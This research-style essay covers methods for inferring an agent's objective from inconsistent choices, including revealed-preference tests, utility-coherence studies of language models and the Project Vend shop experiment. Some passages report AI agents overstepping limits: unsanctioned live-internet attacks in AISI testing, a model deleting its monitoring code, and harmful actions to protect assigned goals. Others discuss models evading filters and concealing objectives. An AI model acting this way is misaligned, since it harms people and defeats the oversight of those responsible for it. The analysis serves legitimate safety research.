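# Inferring a stable objective from an agent's noisy and inconsistent behavior

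## What it means for inconsistent behavior to have an objective behind it

An agent is anything that acts in response to its situation, such as a person, an animal, a company or a computer program. Its objective is whatever its behavior is directed at, which an observer may describe in words or as a function that assigns numbers to outcomes. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists all try to recover objectives from behavior. This is easier when the agent is competent and steady, but most agents make errors, contradict themselves and change course. The observer then has to decide how much of the behavior comes from an objective and how much from something else.

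Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the AI company put its language model Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of an office shop in San Francisco for about a month in 2025. Anthropic instructed the model, nicknamed Claudius, to generate profits by stocking popular products. It could search the web, set prices, contact wholesalers and chat with customers, almost all of them Anthropic employees. Some of its actions seemed aimed at profit, such as finding suppliers for an obscure Dutch chocolate milk and starting a pre-order service. But it also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, gave things away, and handed out discount codes to people who pressed for them, and the shop lost money. One employee asked whether a 25% staff discount was wise when 99% of the customers were staff. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced a plan to eliminate discount codes, but was offering them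 again within days. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind.

### Four explanations

Perhaps Claudius pursued profit throughout and slipped at random. Language models choose their words partly by chance, so the same request can meet with a discount on Monday and a refusal on Tuesday. But random slips should go both ways, with some customers paying too much and others too little, and most of the pricing errors that Anthropic lists favored the customer. (The refused $100 did not, so the pattern has at least one exception.)

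Anthropic leans toward explaining the behavior as a systematic bias, a departure from the best action that recurs in the same direction and does not average out. It speculates that training the model as a helpful assistant made it far too willing to grant requests immediately. False beliefs have a similar effect. An agent that is wrong about its costs can sell at a loss while trying to make a profit. Claudius quoted prices for metal cubes without looking up what they cost, and for a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist.

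The goal may also have changed. Claudius may have been aiming for a healthy business when discussing pricing policy, and for a satisfied customer when talking to someone who wanted a discount code. Goals can shift with context like this, or over time, as when a lawyer leaves the law for music. A shift with context would explain the return of the discount codes fairly well, but forgetting would explain it about equally well, because the model relied on notes and couldn't process the shop's full history at once.

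Finally, Claudius may have had no stable goal. It may simply have produced whatever reply suited the latest message, with nothing carrying over from one conversation to the next. On April 1, Claudius told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic does not know what set this off, and the episode lends some support to the idea that there was no stable goal. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post about investigating why AI models act as they do, raises the possibility that a model holds a belief at one point in a text and lacks it at another. In that case, investigators could be looking for coherent, human-like motives that do not exist.

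More than one explanation can apply at once, and the distinction between them depends partly on how we describe the behavior. Eagerness to please could be a bias that interfered with Claudius's pursuit of profit, or an objective in its own right. Both descriptions fit the sales Claudius actually made, but they lead to different predictions about what it would do elsewhere. Stating the problem formally helps show why.

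### The problem in exact form

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, a simple mathematical model of acting over time. For example, a shop might have quiet days, when customers expect to pay the list price, and haggling days, when they expect to pay less. Each day the shopkeeper either holds the price or cuts it. The next day is quiet if she holds and a haggling day if she cuts, because customers hear about the cut. Her daily profits are as follows.

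| Today | Hold the price | Cut the price |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet | $2, then a quiet day | $3, then a haggling day |
| Haggling | $0, then a quiet day | $1, then a haggling day |

"Quiet" and "haggling" are the states. A state includes everything about the present that bears on what happens next, so that the earlier history makes no further difference; this is what "Markov" refers to. Holding and cutting are the actions. Here each action leads to a certain next state, but in general the model gives a probability for each possible transition. A policy is the rule, possibly random, that gives the agent's action in each state: "always hold" is one policy, and "cut only on haggling days" is another. A reward function assigns a number to each state, action or transition, and in the table that number is the day's profit. The last ingredient is the discount factor, a number γ between 0 and 1 that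 sets how much later rewards count. The agent's aim, in this model, is to make the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

as large as possible, where r₀ is today's reward, r₁ is tomorrow's, and so on.

In this shop, a price cut always brings in $1 more today and costs $2 tomorrow. A shopkeeper who pursues profit should therefore cut if 1 > 2γ, or γ < 0.5, and hold if γ is above 0.5. With γ = 0.9, starting on a quiet day, holding forever is worth $20 in discounted profit and cutting forever $12.

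That calculation goes from a reward function to a policy, and inferring an objective reverses it. An observer who watches the shopkeeper cut the price every day and wants to know her reward function needs a behavioral model, the assumed rule by which an objective produces actions, including the agent's errors. If the observer assumes that she plans perfectly with γ = 0.9, then profit cannot be her reward function, and something like "1 for every grateful customer" fits better. Profit does fit if she plans perfectly but hardly cares about tomorrow. It also fits with γ = 0.9 if she wrongly believes that customers forget yesterday's prices, because a cut then seems to cost her nothing. So the same fully observed policy is compatible with an unusual objective, an impatient agent or a false belief.

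Machine learning researchers call this problem inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Russell first posed it in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998), and Ng and Russell formalized it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Ng and Russell intended it for learning a skill from someone who has it and for finding out what reward function a natural system is optimizing. They assumed that the observed behavior was optimal but still found that many reward functions made the same policy optimal, so they added heuristics for choosing among them.

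Much of the field still assumes a capable demonstrator. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) describe IRL as finding a reward function that explains an expert's demonstrations. Claudius was not an expert shopkeeper, and people are often not experts at getting what they want either. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) point out that human departures from rationality are systematic and come from forgetfulness, planning only a short way ahead and false beliefs, as well as from biases such as loss aversion. An observer of such an agent knows neither its reward function nor what they call its planner, the part of the agent that turns a reward function into a policy, biases included.

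How much this matters depends on how the observer will use the inferred objective. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) note that a wrong reward function is acceptable to someone who only wants a machine to imitate a skill, as long as it helps the imitation, but not to someone who wants to know what the agent is trying to achieve. Most IRL algorithms use fairly simple behavioral models, usually optimal behavior plus some noise. Skalse and Abate think that no realistic model of human behavior will be entirely free of misspecification, which is a mismatch between the assumed behavioral model and how the agent actually acts. The practical question is then how wrong the model can be before the inferred objective is badly wrong too.

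### Why an inferred objective has to predict something new

An observer can fit an objective to any behavior by assigning a reward of 1 to each action the agent took and 0 to every alternative. By this method, Claudius's objective was to give those codes to those people, turn down $100 for the soft drink, and promise a delivery in a blazer on April 1, and it pursued that objective perfectly. The method would have worked just as well if Claudius had done the opposite every time, so the perfect fit is not evidence that it had an objective. Armstrong and Mindermann prove more generally that any reward function fits any policy, given a suitable planner. Attributing an objective to an agent is a real claim only if it rules out some behavior that the observer has not yet seen.

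Predicting more of the same behavior is a weak test of a proposed objective. Anyone who has watched the shopkeeper cut her price for a hundred days can predict the next cut by assuming that she will carry on. Knowing her objective improves on this extrapolation when the situation changes, because the objective still applies even though the old policy may not. Suppose that a price cut now loses $1 on the day instead of gaining $1. A shopkeeper who pursues profit will stop cutting, whether she was impatient or misinformed, while one who enjoys grateful customers may well continue. To separate impatience from misinformation, we could restore the $1 gain and show her a ledger of what happened on the day after each cut. If she cares about later profits and was merely wrong about her customers, she will start to hold her price. If she was impatient, she will keep cutting, because what happens the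 day after doesn't matter to her.

Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) describes something like a second trial for Claudius, in which the company brought in newer models, better tools and a second AI agent, built on the same underlying model, to act as chief executive and impose discipline. After it arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80%. But the executive tripled the number of refunds, doubled the number of store credits, and approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it denied them. This is what we would expect if the objective in the first phase had been to please the customer, since generosity would then come out elsewhere when discounts became harder to give. An objective of handing out discount codes would give no reason to expect more refunds.

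This is only suggestive, because nobody appears to have written the prediction down beforehand, several things changed at once, and the shop was also growing, which by itself tends to produce more refunds. An agent that pursued profit but had a strong bias toward granting requests would have produced the same result.

Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, ran a more controlled test on a single model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They studied conflicts in which the model must either do something harmful to preserve a goal or refuse and lose the goal. They first asked it, pair by pair, which of two goals would be worse to lose, and separately which of two harms was more severe. From the answers they fitted one number for the importance of each goal and one for the severity of each harm. These numbers ordered 99%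 of the goal pairs and 98% of the harm pairs as the model had, but they had been fitted to those same answers. As a stronger test, they combined the two scales to predict how the model would resolve conflicts between a goal and a harm, including conflicts they had held back. A simple additive rule explained over half of the variation in the held-back conflicts.

Some structure in the model's choices carried over from one kind of question to another, though much of the variation remained unexplained. When Jaipersaud and Creager wrapped the same conflicts in a fictional story, the model refused more often overall, but the ranking of conflicts from most to least likely to end in harm stayed mostly the same. Someone who had inferred the trade-off from the bare questions would have been roughly right about which conflicts were riskiest in the story, but wrong about how often the model would choose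 harm.

### Why the difference matters for AI systems

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* considers an AI company that catches its model deleting the code that monitors it. The model may have been confused, for example because it was trying to make the system faster and did not realize what the code was for. In that case, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a person approves them would be enough. If the model meant to escape monitoring, the post argues, it will find a way around the filter, and the company needs stronger and more expensive measures. The deleted code looks the same in either case. Investigators call the act a mistake if the model did not realize it was causing harm, and misalignment if it knowingly went against the user's intent.

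Real incidents have raised the same question. In 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the institute's researchers could not yet tell in August to what extent the agent "believed it was in a fictional test scenario". Telling the agent that its targets were real might be enough to prevent the behavior if a false belief caused it, but not if the agent already knew and went ahead anyway. The institute's October study, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, examines why Mythos 5 pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack,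 meaning an attack through software that other people rely on.

A false belief is a more plausible explanation for Claude's behavior in four other incidents that Anthropic investigated. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. An agent with acceptable aims could do real damage under those conditions, but the error doesn't show whether Claude's aims were acceptable.

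### The order of the work

An investigator facing an agent like this can first use exact tests from economics to check whether its choices are consistent enough for any single objective to fit. If they aren't, the next step is to find out whether the variation is random, drifts over time or comes from switching between goals. The investigator can then fit an objective, assuming at first that the agent's errors are random, and work out which objectives the data could never distinguish. Systematic errors make the fitting harder, and there are proofs that observation alone cannot separate goals from biases. The investigator therefore also needs to measure what the agent is able to do, to avoid mistaking a missing ability for a missing goal, and to run experiments that change the agent's situation to see whether its behavior changes too. Those experiments are harder to trust when the agent may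 be concealing its objective, so the investigator has to address that possibility before concluding what the objective is.

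## Testing whether choices are consistent enough to reflect one objective

We can test whether any single objective could explain an agent's choices if we have a record of what it chose and what it passed over, even if we don't know what it should have chosen. The tests below are ordered roughly from easiest to hardest to pass.

### Repeating a choice and reordering the options

The simplest test is to offer the same choice repeatedly. Someone who takes tea over coffee on nine mornings out of ten probably prefers tea, while someone who takes it on five has shown no preference. A language model's answer must also be one of the options offered, and *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) measures the probability of this with a completeness index. But a model can give the same answer repeatedly without having a preference between the options. A setting called temperature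 controls how much chance enters its choice of words, and at zero it gives nearly the same answer every time, whatever that answer depends on.

An agent's choice may depend on which option comes first. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would rather receive $3,000 (option A) or a car (option B). It chose A, and when they swapped the options it chose A again, which was now the car. It chose $10,000 over the car in either order, and the car over $1,000. Claude 3.5 Sonnet similarly tended to choose B.

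Mazeika and colleagues think the model answers A in both orders when it is indifferent but has to pick something. They averaged the answers over both orders, which turns a constant A into a 50–50 split. Their fitted utilities then predicted held-out choices better, which supports their reading. But someone who values $3,000 and a car equally should take the money once it rises to $3,100. If GPT-4o kept answering A all the way up to $8,000, it would be better to say that it had no ranking of the two over a wide range. Three amounts of money are too few to show how wide that range is.

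The wording and format of a question can also change a model's answers. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, put 180 survey questions, on subjects such as the importance of religion, to five models including GPT-4o. They reversed the order of the answer scale, or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between the human populations of different countries, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also had the models rate pairs of job application letters that differed in cultural tone. Many ratings shifted when a model had to give reasons first, or when the prompt gave it the role of a career coach instead of a hiring manager. But letters that differed in their attitude to hierarchy got much the same ratings under most of the changes.

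### Cycles and fitted utilities

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No scores for the three options can reproduce these choices, because A would have to score higher than itself. Preferences without such cycles are called transitive. An agent that flipped a coin for every pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three options, on average.

Mazeika and colleagues looked for cycles in the choices of 23 language models over 500 outcomes, which ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. Each prompt described two outcomes and required the model to say which it preferred. In the largest models, the probability of a cycle in a randomly sampled triple of outcomes was below 1%. Cycles were rarer in models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge used as a proxy for scale.

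Consistent choices alone are weak evidence of values. A program that always picks the outcome whose description comes first alphabetically never produces a preference cycle, and it also passes the repetition and reordering tests.

Mazeika and colleagues went further and fitted a utility function to each model's choices. They used a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in which the agent's utility for an outcome o varies from one occasion to the next along a bell curve with mean μ(o) and variance σ²(o). The probability that it picks x over y is then

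P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is ½, the fraction equals 1 and the agent picks the better outcome 84% of the time. If the means are equal, it picks each outcome half the time. (Boltzmann rationality, a behavioral model that comes up later, has a slightly different curve in place of Φ.)

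The formula gives each of the 500 outcomes a mean utility and a variance. Because the means can always be ranked, the formula fits badly wherever preferences are cyclic, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. A good fit is therefore evidence that the choices are consistent. The formula uses only 1,000 numbers to describe choices between 124,750 pairs of outcomes, and it would not fit well if those choices were arbitrary. The fitted utilities predicted choices more accurately in larger language models, which also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results, as expected utility theory requires. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that coherent value systems emerge as language models scale up.

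They also tested the result by translating the questions into six other languages, adding typos, relabeling the options, and embedding the questions in software engineering logs. The utilities fitted to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini barely changed. This result and Khan and colleagues' findings are probably both right, though they seem to conflict at first. A correlation across outcomes as far apart in value as a kayak and a global catastrophe will stay high even if many close comparisons flip. Averaging over many comparisons, with the options shown in both orders, also removes much of the instability seen in single answers. The fitted utilities are therefore more trustworthy for ranking outcomes that are far apart in value than for ranking those that are close.

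*Utility Engineering* reports that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan and colleagues took the same 11 countries and had the model rate its preference between saving a person from one country and saving a person from another. GPT-4o ranked some countries above others on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but it chose "No preference" for every pair when a five-point scale offered that as the midpoint. Khan and colleagues conclude that such preferences largely result from how the question is asked.

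But forcing a choice can't easily create a ranking where none exists. A model with no preference should split evenly across the two orders, as GPT-4o did with the car and the $3,000, and that would favor no country. The model may have a weak preference that it acts on only to break ties, or it may have a strong one along with a learned habit of professing equality. Unequal numbers would help distinguish these explanations. If the preference only breaks ties, the model should choose two lives over one regardless of country, whereas a model that values lives in one country ten times as much as lives in another should still choose the one life in the favored country. An informative test would combine unequal numbers with a neutral answer. Khan and colleagues compared only one life with one life, and Mazeika and colleagues, who derived their exchange rates from curves fitted to choices over varying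 numbers of lives, never offered a neutral answer.

### Choosing under a budget

Pairwise choices reveal contradictions, but purchases also show how costly those contradictions are, because goods have prices. In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed inferring a shopper's preferences from what she buys, an approach known as revealed preference. If she buys one basket when she could have afforded another, she presumably likes the first at least as much. Samuelson's axiom covered pairs of purchases. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Houthakker extended it to chains of purchases in 1950, and Afriat proved the central theorem in 1967.

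The modern version is the generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. Basket x ranks above basket y if the agent bought x when y cost no more. Rankings are transitive, so if x ranks above y and y above z, then x ranks above z. GARP requires that if x ranks above y, the agent never buys y when x is strictly cheaper.

For example, suppose apples cost $1 and pears $2, and a shopper buys 2 apples and 4 pears for $10 when she could have bought 4 apples and 2 pears for $8. The next week the prices swap, and she buys 4 apples and 2 pears for $10 when 2 apples and 4 pears would have cost $8. She violates the axiom because her choices rank each basket above the other, and each was strictly cheaper when she passed it over. If she prefers more fruit to less, no fixed taste for fruit explains this, because each week she could have bought the other basket and spent the remaining $2 on extra fruit.

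Afriat's theorem connects the axiom to objectives. A finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if there is a utility function, increasing in every good, for which each purchase was the best the agent could afford. Both conditions hold exactly when one can find a number uₜ for each purchase t (the utility of the basket) and a positive number λₜ (roughly, the value of an extra dollar at the time) such that, for every pair of purchases s and t,

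uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ × (cost of basket s at the prices of purchase t − cost of basket t at those prices).

For the fruit shopper, this gives u₂ − u₁ ≤ −2λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ −2λ₂. Adding these gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible because both λs are positive. With hundreds of purchases, a computer can check the inequalities by linear programming. Any solution also yields a utility function that fits the purchases. Krishnamurthy (2025) points out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* that this function is never the only one that fits, because any increasing transformation of it explains the same purchases.

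One slip is enough to violate GARP, so economists usually report how badly an agent violates it. The most common measure is the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), which counts x as ranking directly above y only if y cost at most a fraction e of what the agent spent on x. Lowering e first discards the comparisons in which y cost almost as much as x. The index is the upper limit of the values of e at which no contradictions remain. The fruit shopper twice passed over a basket that cost 8/10 of what she spent, so her contradiction remains until e falls below 0.8, and her index is 0.8. Under the interpretation in *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026), it is as if she threw away 20% of her budget.

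The index depends on the worst contradiction and ignores how many there are. If the shopper makes those two purchases among a hundred, and the other 98 are consistent, her index is still 0.8. The Houtman–Maks index, which is the largest share of purchases that satisfies GARP, would be 99%. Other measures calculate how much money a trader could extract from the agent. Here a trader could pay $8 for the basket that the shopper passes over and sell it to her for $10 when the prices swap, making $4 on every $20 she spends.

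Some violations may also come from errors in the observer's records. Krishnamurthy describes a statistical test that adds slack to Afriat's inequalities and finds the smallest amount that makes them solvable, which is $2 for the fruit shopper. The observer rejects utility maximization only if recording errors would rarely require that much slack. This keeps the false rejection rate below a chosen limit if the observer knows how the errors are distributed.

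Language models do well on budget tests. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 budgets to allocate in four domains, including food and risky investments. The model's average consistency index was above 0.997 in each domain, higher than that of human subjects in comparable experiments. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) found that four models all scored significantly higher than simulated agents that chose at random, although Llama did worse than people on choices involving risk.

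The comparison with random choice matters because on some sets of budgets even random choices rarely violate GARP. If prices never change and only income does, an agent that spends its whole budget can't violate GARP whatever it buys. Andrews notes that Chen and colleagues used only two goods and fairly few budgets, which was enough for their purposes, but harder tests are possible. Even a perfect score may mean little. A program that always spends half its budget on each of two goods has an index of exactly 1, because that rule happens to maximize the product of the two quantities. Consistency can also be fragile. Andrews cites Wen (2025), who found that assigning a model a role such as "economist" or "biotechnology expert" substantially reduced its compliance with GARP.

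### Varying one valued feature

A utility function that fits the 500 outcomes in *Utility Engineering* well can predict choices between pairs that nobody asked about, but only among outcomes that the model has already ranked. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue in *Incoherent Values?* that utility functions of this kind are easy to obtain, and that real values should extend to new cases. If a model prefers a pay raise to a vacation, it should also prefer a bigger raise to the same vacation.

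Ajayi and colleagues took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, changing one feature at a time, which gave them ladders of seven tiers. GPT-5.5 then judged the order of the tiers, and the researchers kept the 100 ladders that passed their checks. They compared every tier with 30 fixed statements on other subjects, 20 times per pair, 10 in each order.

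Each pairing of a ladder with a comparison statement gives a curve of seven win rates, and each model has 3,000 such curves. A curve is strictly monotone if the win rate never falls as the tier rises, so a single dip from 0.50 to 0.48 disqualifies it.

On average, 59.5% of curves passed across 16 model configurations, with pass rates ranging from 10.1% to 80.1%. The table gives the results for three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with and without step-by-step reasoning before the answer. Direct accuracy is how often the model preferred the higher of two tiers from the same ladder. The last column is the share of curves with a statistically significant trend.

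| Model | Reasoning | Direct accuracy | Strictly monotone | Significant trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | Off | 95.8% | 25.3% | 86.1% |
| Nano | On | 98.5% | 58.2% | 76.8% |
| Mini | Off | 98.4% | 54.1% | 82.3% |
| Mini | On | 99.2% | 74.3% | 70.0% |
| Standard | Off | 99.0% | 41.3% | 77.2% |
| Standard | On | 99.4% | 58.6% | 66.3% |

The models almost always recognized the better tier when they saw two tiers side by side, but they often failed to apply that ranking in comparisons with a third statement. Reasoning helped models of every size, and it helped Nano most.

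Size did not reliably help, since Mini beat Standard in both conditions. This is fairly weak evidence against the idea that coherence grows with scale. The three models belong to one family, and companies often train small models to imitate larger ones, so the effect of size is hard to isolate. Mazeika and colleagues also compared a much wider range of models, on a different property. Andrews calls the strength of their finding contested, which seems fair.

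### How serious the reversals are

Ajayi and colleagues also used less strict measures, which suggest more order than the 59.5% pass rate does. For each curve, they found the closest one that never reverses direction, and it explained 93% of the variation in win rates on average. A test for an ordered trend was significant in 77.2% of curves.

They also checked whether the tiers helped to predict choices that they had set aside. For each ladder, they fitted a formula to 80% of the pairings of a tier with a comparison statement:

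log-odds of choosing the ladder statement = a + b(t − 4) + g,

where t is the tier, b is the effect of moving up one tier, and g is a separate adjustment for each comparison statement. They scored the predictions by how often the formula gave a higher probability to a trial in which the model chose the ladder statement than to one in which it did not. Guessing would score 50%. The formula scored 91.8% on the remaining pairings, against 66.4% when they shuffled the tier labels. So the models do respond to the feature that the ladders vary, and mostly in a regular way.

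Strict monotonicity is too strict a test in at least one case. The base version of GLM-4.5, which has had no training as an assistant, has the lowest score, 10.1%. Yet the closest monotone curve explained 96.4% of its variation, the second-highest figure, so most of its reversals must be small. Ajayi and colleagues scored this model by the probabilities it assigned to each answer instead of by counting answers, which probably yields finely graded win rates, where even a trivial dip counts as a failure.

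The criterion is also too lenient in one respect, because a flat curve passes. A model that rejects the ladder statement at every tier passes whether or not it has any preference about the feature. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest share of monotone curves but the lowest share of significant trends (58.0%), and its average win rates changed little from tier to tier. Reasoning also raised the share of monotone curves and lowered the share of significant trends in GPT-5.4 at every size. Some of the apparent gain from reasoning may therefore come from firmer verdicts that no longer vary with the tier.

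The two research groups' results are also more compatible than they look. If tier 4 beats a comparison statement 90% of the time and tier 5 beats it 80% of the time, the curve fails, but the model still prefers both tiers to the statement, so there is no cycle. The Thurstonian formula even allows some dips of this kind, because an outcome with a higher mean utility but more variance can win less often against a weak rival. If a model picks tier 5 over tier 4 at least 90% of the time, the formula allows tier 5 to do worse than tier 4 against a third statement only where both win at least 90% of the time or both lose at least 90% of the time. In that case, a fitted utility function can produce a fall from 98% to 95% but not one from 60% to 40%. Counting the reversals of each kind would help settle the dispute more than the overall pass rate does.

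Ajayi and colleagues note that some neighboring tiers may still be too similar for a model to tell apart, although the high direct accuracy makes this unlikely to explain most failures. They also report that reasoning models were more consistent about life and species (89%) than about personal freedom (39%), and suggest that the models reproduce disagreements in their training text. That is plausible, but there are only three ladders for personal freedom and four for life and species.

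### What a pass or a failure allows one to conclude

Afriat's theorem is an if-and-only-if result, so once an agent's choices pass, no further test of the same data could reject the claim that the agent maximizes some utility function, as Andrews points out. An agent can pass without weighing its options, as the program that splits its budget in half does. A pass also does not identify the utility function, which could be a terrible one, but it does justify going on to fit an objective.

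A failure rules out one unchanging objective, defined over the options as the observer described them and pursued without error. The fruit shopper may have violated any of these conditions. She may have wanted pears one week and apples the next, or she may have made a mistake. Or she may judge quality by price and buy more of whichever fruit costs more, in which case her choices are consistent with an objective that includes perceived quality, which the observer left out of the description. She could even have failed on purpose. Krishnamurthy discusses how a radar that optimizes its signals might hide its utility function from an adversary by deliberately making worse choices than it could. Small failures matter less. An agent with an efficiency index of 0.99 is close enough to having an objective for most purposes, provided that the budgets gave it a real chance to fail.

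A further limit of the tests on language models is that the choices involving cars and fruit were hypothetical. Economists infer revealed preferences from what people do and learn stated preferences by asking. The experiments on language models in this section mostly concern stated preferences, even when they use methods designed for revealed preferences.

There is some evidence that a model's stated choices predict its other answers. Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, compared with 36.6% for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. But these are still answers rather than actions. Andrews also cites Yamin and colleagues (2026), who found that the probabilities models state do not fully explain their decisions.

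An agent's stated choices can differ widely from what it does. Claudius, for example, planned to end discount codes but soon dropped the plan. An investigator who wants to predict conduct from stated choices should therefore write down the predictions, give the agent tools and a real task, and compare the predictions with what the agent does.

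## Telling random variation from drift and from switching between goals

An agent that fails a consistency test may have one objective and slip at random, lose its objective as a task goes on, or alternate between several objectives. An investigator can start to separate these possibilities by running the agent on the same task many times. Errors that recur in every run aren't due to chance, but errors that appear in only some runs might be.

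### Splitting the error into bias and variance

Suppose an agent answers questions that have two options, and we know which option is right. We can write the right answer as the pair (1, 0) and the wrong one as (0, 1). The squared error of a single run is the sum of the squared differences between the agent's answer and the right one, so it is 0 for a right answer and 2 for a wrong one. Averaged over many runs, it splits exactly into two parts:

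error = bias² + variance.

Bias² is the squared distance between the agent's average answer and the right answer. Variance is the average squared distance between its individual answers and that average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error.

A stubborn agent and an erratic one can each be wrong 40% of the time. The stubborn agent gives the same answers in every run, so its variance and error-incoherence are both 0, and its whole error, 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, is bias².

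The erratic agent is right 60% of the time on every question, so its average answer is (0.6, 0.4) and its bias² is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. The squared distance from that average is 0.32 for a right answer and 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72 for a wrong one, so the variance is 0.6 × 0.32 + 0.4 × 0.72 = 0.48. Bias² and variance again add up to 0.8, but the error-incoherence is 0.48/0.8 = 0.6.

Accuracy alone can't distinguish these agents, but someone looking for an objective should treat them very differently. The stubborn agent's errors need an explanation, and the obvious next step is to look for what the questions it gets wrong have in common. The erratic agent's errors have no such pattern. Taking a majority vote over enough runs would make nearly all the erratic agent's answers right, but it wouldn't improve the stubborn agent's.

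A high error-incoherence ratio means that an agent's mistakes don't repeat, and an agent can have a high ratio while making very few mistakes. If an agent is right with probability p on a two-option question, its bias² is 2(1 − p)² and its variance is 2p(1 − p), so its error-incoherence on that question is p. An agent that flips a coin scores 0.5, and one that is right 99% of the time on every question scores 0.99.

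### How language models fail on long tasks

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) argued that people are intelligent but still a "hot mess" of shifting and self-undermining objectives, and that an AI system might fail in the same way instead of pursuing one bad goal. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used the bias–variance split to measure which kind of failure is more common. In summer 2025 they tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge (GPQA and MMLU), real software problems (SWE-bench), and questions about safety-related attitudes, such as how the model would feel about being disconnected.

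They collected at least 30 answers to each question. For the science and knowledge questions, they used ten sets of worked examples in the prompt and drew three answers with each set. For the software problems, they recorded which automated tests the model's code passed in each run. A test that the code fails every time adds only bias, while one that it fails half the time adds equal amounts of bias² and variance. For the multiple-choice results, they mostly used logarithms of probabilities to split the error into bias and variance, but squared error gave similar results.

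When Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by how long the models reasoned about them, error-incoherence rose with length. For the multiple-choice safety questions, they show only the question sets that had a noticeable trend, so the pattern may be less general there. They picked one question about being disconnected for its unusually high variance. Sonnet 4 answered it differently in almost every run, so an investigator who had asked it only once could have reported either attitude toward disconnection.

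Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain the trend. To control for it, Hägele and colleagues split the runs on each question at the median length. Accuracy was about the same in both halves, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer half. But giving the models a larger reasoning budget slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. This suggests that unusually long runs more often result from trouble than cause it.

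Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions, but on the hardest questions it stayed level or rose with model size, though the trend was noisy. In a separate survey, five people ranked 60 AI models, humans, animals and organizations by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent, but these rankings are the impressions of only 11 people.

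Hägele and colleagues also trained small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the models grew, bias fell faster than variance. The researchers conclude that models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably. But these models always took their most probable step, so the variance came from the 4,096 different starting points and not from chance.

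Averaging several answers reduces variance but does not change bias. With o4-mini on GPQA, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, up to 32. For the erratic agent above, averaging four answers would cut the variance from 0.48 to 0.12 and the error-incoherence from 0.6 to about 0.27. An agent acting in the world can rarely do this, because it usually can't undo an action and try again.

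### What error-incoherence leaves out

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critical blog post, objects that the measure is only a ratio. It describes a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of this model's error is variance, but the error is so small that the ratio offers no reassurance about what the model might competently pursue. Sohl-Dickstein, who also co-wrote the 2026 study, replied that such a model would still be safer than one whose error is mostly bias, because any wrong goal it pursued would vary between copies of the model and over time. That is a fair point about the model's errors, but it doesn't answer the critic's complaint that the ratio can rise while a model becomes more capable and reliable.

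According to the post, inability also counts as bias. The smallest models in the bowl experiment consistently get stuck before they reach the lowest point, but nobody would infer that getting stuck is their goal. Sohl-Dickstein accepts that a broken model which always gives the same answer is perfectly coherent by this measure. This is a serious limitation for anyone inferring objectives, and distinguishing inability from a wrong goal requires separate tests of what the agent can do.

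Bias is also defined only relative to a correct answer. Anthropic told Claudius to make a profit, so an observer could measure its bias against that target, but someone trying to discover an unknown objective has no such target. They can still measure variance. For open-ended safety questions, Hägele and colleagues converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how widely the answers scattered. They note that even when a target exists, bias combines the model's departure from its training goal with that goal's departure from what the developers intended.

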